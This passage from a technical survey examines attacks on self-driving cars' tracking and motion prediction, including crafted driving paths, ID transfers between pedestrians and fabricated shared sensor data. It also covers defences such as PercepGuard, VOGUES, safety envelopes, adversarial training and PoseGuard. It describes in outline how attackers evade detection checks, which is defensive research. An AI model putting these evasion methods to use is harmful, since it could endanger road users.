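PercepGuard uses a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward. The network receives the position, height and width of an object's bounding box in each frame, and uses the sequence to predict whether the object is a car, a person or something else. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It can do this with five frames, which take about 0.17 seconds at thirty frames a second.

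On BDD100K, a set of real driving videos, the detector raised false alarms for 5% of objects and caught more than 99% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about it. Detection fell to about 86% when the attacker also tried to make the car's bounding box match a person's in shape and movement. The movement can look plausible because a car keeping pace with the victim vehicle barely moves in the image, just like a pedestrian ahead of a victim vehicle that has almost stopped.

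Man and colleagues therefore also gave the network the victim's speed and the object's relative speed. A person cannot keep pace with a car on a motorway, so these speeds can reveal that an object has been falsely labelled as a person. In simulation, this raised detection to 99%. Detection fell to 85% when the attacker could also falsify the victim's speed sensor, and to 73% when the attacker could falsify lidar too.

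PercepGuard is poorly suited to adversarial trajectories because the road user's movement matches its class. A car that drifts within its lane to fake a lane change still moves like a car. For ID transfers, Wang and colleagues assume in AdvTraj's threat model that attacker and target belong to the same class, so the combined track may still look like that of one pedestrian.

The closest test supports this. Lou and colleagues applied PercepGuard to their attack that makes a parked car seem to move, and it flagged 4 of 400 scenes. Its false alarm rate on BDD100K would predict more flags than that even without an attack, although the two tests used different data. The check for impossible turns flagged 178 scenes. The attack used false motion, whereas a crafted path is real motion, so PercepGuard would probably do no better against a crafted path.

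Attackers who know about such checks can also avoid them when falsifying a camera's output. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on camera systems that follow a single target. A version of the attack designed to keep the target's apparent movement consistent reduced PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%.

### Are the object's parts where they should be?

An attacker who displaces a car's box can make the car appear to change lanes, and a class check may miss this because changing lanes can be normal behaviour for a car. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the object is inside its box. It locates parts such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers, draws a box around each set of parts, and tries to pair each of these boxes with one from the tracker. If an attack has moved the tracker's box away from a pedestrian, the parts remain where the pedestrian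 is and the pairing fails.

A second network learns how the parts normally move over time. It is meant to catch an attacker who also falsifies the parts' positions, since this often gives the body an unnatural shape. Muller and colleagues report that VOGUES detected 99.5% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones when the attacker did not know about the defense. Its false alarm rate for self-driving cars was 1.8%.

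With a crafted path, however, every box contains the right parts. An ID transfer swaps two labels without moving either box, and the pairing step compares boxes and object classes, not track IDs. The pairing step would therefore find one complete person in each box and raise no alarm.

*PhySense* presents a defence that combines several kinds of reasoning to detect and correct wrong class labels. Correct labels could help a tracker that discards an object's history whenever its class changes, as Uber's did before its fatal crash, but a crafted path does not cause wrong labels.

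Five of the six researchers behind VOGUES had worked on PercepGuard, and all six later worked on AdvTraj. The AdvTraj paper suggests that the two checks may detect attacks that create false boxes, but does not list either check among the countermeasures to AdvTraj.

### Newer checks, and one for genuine motion

Two other defences also look for disagreement between sources of information. *AD$^2$* (2026) compares images from cameras with overlapping views and from successive moments. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the outlines from a separate segmentation model. Both defences target altered images. But when a real car wobbles in its lane, every camera records the same wobble, and the detector and the segmentation model find the car in the same place.

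*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) comes closer to the problem because its attacker really moves, as in an adversarial trajectory. It considers an uncrewed attack boat disguised as a harmless one. The defence uses a camera to identify the type of boat, then compares its speed and rate of approach to the protected site with recorded traffic of that type.

Reifschneider added simulated attacks to recorded ship movements. When boats labelled as recreational headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, the approach check flagged 94% to 95% of them, while a speed check alone flagged 12%. Together, the checks falsely flagged 4.9% of all normal traffic and 12.3% of recreational boats.

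An attacker can avoid both checks by moving slowly, but then takes at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles, which gives the defender time to respond. A late turn towards the site can still cut the warning to about a minute. The defence works because a fast, direct approach is unusual for many harmless boats. A driver faking a lane change, however, may need to move only a few tens of centimetres within a few seconds, so neither the distance nor the duration stands out as clearly.

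None of the 2026 studies discussed here tests a tracker countermeasure or a motion alarm against a path crafted to mislead a self-driving car.

### Looking for the switch instead of the attacker

A tracker could check for signs that an ID has passed from one person to another. For example, if the person labelled 1 wore black before overlapping with another person and white afterwards, the tracker could swap the two labels and correct both histories.

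The tracker would have to stop updating the stored appearance while the boxes overlap, then compare appearances again once they separate. If the attacker has stopped and the target walks on at 1.1 m/s across the camera's view, half-metre-wide boxes that fully overlap take about 0.45 seconds to separate. The car may have started to brake by then, but the repair would keep the mixed-up history from affecting later forecasts. The comparison would not work if the two people looked alike.

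The combined history may also contain an impossible jump. If the two people are half a metre apart and the tracker receives ten positions a second, the person under label 1 appears to reach a sideways speed of 5 m/s within one frame. That requires an acceleration of 50 m/s², which no pedestrian can achieve. A check for such jumps would have to use the original detections, because the Kalman filter smooths out part of the jump.

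Small jumps are harder to recognise. At ten positions a second, errors of 5 cm in the detected positions can make a steadily walking person appear to accelerate at up to 20 m/s², so a lower threshold would cause false alarms. A switch between people 20 cm apart produces the same apparent acceleration and would be difficult to distinguish from measurement noise.

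## Can a car stay safe when its view of others' motion is wrong?

A car can stay safe, within limits, when its view of others' motion is wrong. Even hardened trackers and predictors make mistakes, so engineers also restrict the harm a wrong track or forecast can do. The main difficulty is that a more cautious car brakes more often, which may be what an attacker wants.

### Keeping a safe distance

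A safety envelope is a distance that the car keeps from others regardless of what its predictor forecasts. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a well-known version called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake hard, and that the car behind speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

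$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or more, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the last two are the cars' braking distances.

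Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_r = 4$ m/s² and $b_f = 8$ m/s². The safe distance is

$$10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40\text{ m},$$

about the same as the two-second rule and far more than the distances at which most of the D4+ crashes occurred.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake at $b_r$ or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_f$. The car can still crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it.

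### What a crafted path can and cannot corrupt

The formula contains no forecast, so an attack that misleads only the predictor does not change the safe distance. But the formula depends on the tracker's speed estimates. If the front car has already slowed to 18 m/s but the Kalman filter still estimates 20 m/s, the victim keeps 40 m when it needs 45 m. An error of 1 m/s in the front car's speed changes the safe distance by about 2.5 m. The same error in the victim's own speed changes it by about 6 m, but another driver has little influence over that estimate.

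The software must also assign each car to a lane. If it wrongly places a car 15 m ahead in the victim's lane, the victim brakes because the gap seems 25 m too short. If it misses a real lane change, it does not apply the rule to that car. Using forecasts to assign lanes therefore makes the envelope vulnerable to the predictor's weaknesses again.

A crafted path cannot change $b_f$, because engineers set this limit in advance, but they can set it too low. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², the safe distance is again 45 m, and an attacker could exploit the 5 m shortfall by braking hard. Assuming unlimited braking would remove this weakness, but the victim would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary and keep 65 m away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about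 each other.

The required response also limits the harm from a false alarm. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, explains that $b_r$ represents comfortable braking, not an emergency stop. In the false lane change, by contrast, the planner chose a deceleration of 12 m/s². *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the safe-distance calculation to other braking patterns, including braking that starts gently.

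### Avoiding every position others could reach

A planner can also calculate every position that another road user could physically reach and keep away from all of them. Suppose the victim and another car, each 1.7 m wide, drive in the middle of neighbouring lanes 3.7 m wide, leaving 2 m between them. If the other car can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², it can move $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, and reaches the victim's path after 1.4 seconds.

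A false lane change has no effect on this calculation, because the reachable positions already include those of a real lane change. An error in the starting position or speed still changes the result. If an ID transfer gives a pedestrian a false sideways speed of 1 m/s, the calculated region shifts by 1 m for every second the car plans ahead.

Avoiding every position that other road users could reach would make normal driving almost impossible, since the victim could hardly ever drive beside another car. Practical planners therefore often ignore positions that a driver could reach only by breaking traffic rules. They may also accept a plan as long as the victim can still switch to a safe stop. An attacker who breaks the rules could exploit the first exception, because the planner does not account for those positions.

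### Planning for several forecasts

Contingency planning prepares for a few likely futures instead of every possible one. The planner chooses a first stretch of driving $u$ that is the same for all forecasts, followed by a separate continuation $w_i$ for each forecast $i$:

$$\min_{u,\,w_1,\dots,w_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,C_i(u,w_i) \quad \text{with every } (u,w_i) \text{ safe if forecast } i \text{ comes true.}$$

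$C_i$ measures lost time and discomfort, and $p_i$ is the probability of each forecast. The victim car can then delay hard braking until it has more information, as long as it can still brake in time.

A crafted path can make a self-driving car predict a likely lane change that never happens, but the car does not have to react immediately. If the path instead keeps a real lane change out of every forecast, the planner prepares no response.

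### Two planners and one false lane change

Suppose the victim is overtaking at 25 m/s. The attacker is 15 m ahead in the next lane, driving at a steady 15 m/s, and a crafted path makes the victim forecast that the attacker is about to move over. If the lane change were real, the victim would have to lose 10 m/s before the gap closed. Braking immediately would take

$$\frac{10^2}{2\times 15} \approx 3.3\text{ m/s}^2.$$

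After half a second, the gap would be 10 m and the victim would need to brake at 5 m/s². After a full second, it would need to brake at 10 m/s², which is usually more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A cautious planner brakes at once, but a contingency planner can wait half a second.

| Situation | Cautious planner brakes at | Contingency planner brakes at |
|---|---|---|
| False forecast disappears within half a second | 3.3 m/s², briefly | 0 |
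| False forecast lasts longer | 3.3 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Lane change is real and correctly forecast | 3.3 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Lane change is real but hidden for one second | 10 m/s², probably too late | 10 m/s², probably too late |

Waiting helps against brief false forecasts, which are also the easiest to cause. If the attacker can sustain the deception, waiting makes the victim brake harder. A planner that avoids every position the other car could reach would not overtake here, because passing takes about 2.4 seconds and the attacker needs only 1.4 seconds to move over. It would avoid the hidden lane change in the last row, but it would also lose time behind every slower car, even when there is no attack.

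Cautious planners are harder to lead into a collision but easier to slow down. Sudden braking can cause a crash if another vehicle is close behind.

Relying on forecasts also lets errors about distant objects cause braking. Zhang and colleagues' survey of sensor attacks describes how attackers can add false points to lidar scans. Creating a false car within 5 m of the victim this way is difficult with modern sensors, but a false moving car further away can be enough to cause braking, because the predictor may extend its path to a point close to the victim. A planner that responded only to present distances would brake less often for such errors, but it would also respond later to real dangers.

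### Training against a hostile driver

Some self-driving systems learn a driving policy, a neural network that chooses the car's acceleration and steering. Researchers can train this policy in simulation against an attacker that also learns. In *VCAT*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) first trained an attacking car to cause crashes, then kept the attacker fixed while the driving policy learned to avoid it. The attacker received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it would not keep repeating one successful manoeuvre.

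In three simulated junction scenes, this attacker caused crashes in 83%, 24% and 46% of runs, compared with 1% to 2% for randomly placed traffic. Without the bonus, it caused crashes in 22%, 7% and 4% of runs. After training, the victim crashed in 3% to 11% of runs against a different learned attacker it had not trained with. In random traffic it crashed in 1% to 3% of runs, so training brought no clear benefit there. Cai and colleagues do not report how the trained victim did against VCAT's own attacker.

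An attacker that only tries to cause crashes may create scenes that no driver could survive. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scenes teach a driving policy to be too cautious, because it crashes whatever it does. In the paper's method, AlignADV, an expert program with access to the other cars' true future positions tries each scene first, and the scene generator learns to favor scenes that the expert survives. This cut the share of unsolvable scenes from 4% to 0.1%. Another network predicts how likely the policy is to succeed in each scene, so training can focus on those it would probably fail.

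*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) presents a related method, SAGE, which gradually makes the attacks more aggressive. It also tests the trained policy against two attack generators that were not used in training, an earlier learned method called CAT and a simple rule-based one. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies adversarial training to two end-to-end models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, using scenes that target each model's weaknesses. The table compares crash rates with and without adversarial training.

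| Method | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignADV | Ordinary traffic | 18.7% | 11.8% |
| AlignADV | Attacks | 40.3% | 31.4% |
| SAGE | Its own attacks | 44% | 31% |
| SAGE | CAT attacks, not used in training | 45% | 31% |
| SAGE | Rule-based attacks, not used in training | 46% | 33% |
| Model-aware scenes, SparseDrive | Closed-loop crash test | 28.0% | 12.2% |
| Model-aware scenes, DiffusionDrive | Closed-loop crash test | 37.5% | 19.2% |

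The SAGE results are good evidence that the gains can carry over to unseen attackers, but policies trained on CAT or rule-based attacks did best against the kind of attack they had trained on. The remaining crash rates are also far too high for real roads, so the table shows how much training helps a research model and can't be used to judge how safe a finished car would be.

A driving policy can crash less often partly because it drives more slowly. In the SAGE study, a policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed less often under attack than one trained without them, but it also drove about a third slower, while the policy trained with SAGE kept its speed.

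Training may have to be specific to each planner. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) found that a simple car-following rule failed against varied manoeuvres such as sudden braking and merging, while a learned policy had trouble mainly at high speed. In the tests on end-to-end models, training on hostile scenes that were not aimed at a particular planner lowered SparseDrive's crash rate to 19.1% but slightly raised DiffusionDrive's, to 38.8%.

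In most of this work, the attacking car really moves dangerously, so the policy learns to handle bad driving rather than wrong data. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead falsified the policy's data on the distance, direction and speed of nearby cars. Their attacker planned several steps ahead, and they trained the policy to act similarly on true and false data. Their follow-up, *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), limited the attacker to a few critical moments. The trained policy crashed in 3.67% of runs, 46% less often than the methods they compared it with. Under continuous attacks, which it had not been trained on, it crashed 27% less often than the best existing methods.

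These two studies address misjudged motion more closely, but the attacker edited the data directly, so the false values did not have to match a path anyone could drive. The policy also controlled only acceleration. The results therefore show that a policy can learn to tolerate some wrong data, but not that it would resist a crafted path.

### Sharing data with other vehicles

In collaborative perception, vehicles or roadside sensors share what they detect. This could help against ID transfers, because a camera at another angle may show two pedestrians separately when one hides the other from the victim. The shared data could also reveal what is behind a vehicle that blocks the view, as in some of the manoeuvres Acero found. It would not expose a false lane change, since the attacker's movement is real.

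Sharing also creates a new way to attack. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) showed that a participating vehicle can send false data that makes a neighbouring car seem to change lanes. No one has to drive a particular path, unlike in the 2022 attack on prediction. The attacker shifts the neighbour's apparent position by at most half a metre in each of three frames, and the victim's tracker and predictor turn the shifts into a lane change.

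Vehicles in such systems often share feature maps, the intermediate results of a neural network. The attacker calculates the features that the neighbouring car would produce in the false position and amplifies them so that they outweigh the honest vehicles' data. In closed-loop simulation, this caused false braking in 9 of 12 runs and cut the victim's speed by about half within a second, although the victim was driving slowly. The reverse attack, which makes a stopped car seem out of the way, delayed braking in 4 of 10 other runs.

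The attack was less effective on real recordings, where the false forecast came within 3 m of the victim in 7% to 11% of scenes, compared with 19% to 50% of simulated scenes.

Existing checks caught at most 13% of these attacks because they detect only large discrepancies, such as a car that only one vehicle reports. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed PoseGuard, which examines only objects that could affect the victim's driving. If the combined data differ from the victim's own sensor data about such an object, PoseGuard compares the features that each vehicle sent for that spot. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated scenes and about half in real recordings.

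PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification. In single-frame tests on simulated data, an attacker who left out the amplification still moved the box as intended in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard then caught only 9% to 15%. The victim could ignore shared data about objects that its own sensors detect well, but it is unclear how to do this reliably without losing information about hidden objects.

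### What the standards require

UN Regulation 155 requires car makers to have a certified system for managing cyber-security risks before they can get a new vehicle type approved. They must assess the risks, protect the vehicle and keep monitoring for attacks once it is on the road. The regulation's list of threats includes forged messages from other vehicles, so it clearly covers false shared data.

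ISO/SAE 21434 describes an engineering process in which manufacturers identify what an attacker could damage and how, rate the feasibility and harm of each attack, and decide how to reduce the risk.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken or hacked, such as when software misjudges an unusual situation. Makers have to search for conditions that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected that no standard covered safe decisions by software that works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, partly addresses that objection.

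An attack by lawful driving fits neither category well. Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a car that drifts within its lane doesn't tamper with any. The weakness fits ISO 21448 better, because the same drift can cause the same error whether or not the driver means to mislead the other car. But ISO 21448 leaves security threats to ISO/SAE 21434, so a carmaker that follows both standards could still overlook the problem.

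A carmaker may accept a dangerous situation in its safety analysis because it is rare in normal traffic, but an attacker can create that situation deliberately and repeatedly. The sensible approach is to fix the weakness as a safety problem but judge the situation's likelihood by how easily someone could cause it.
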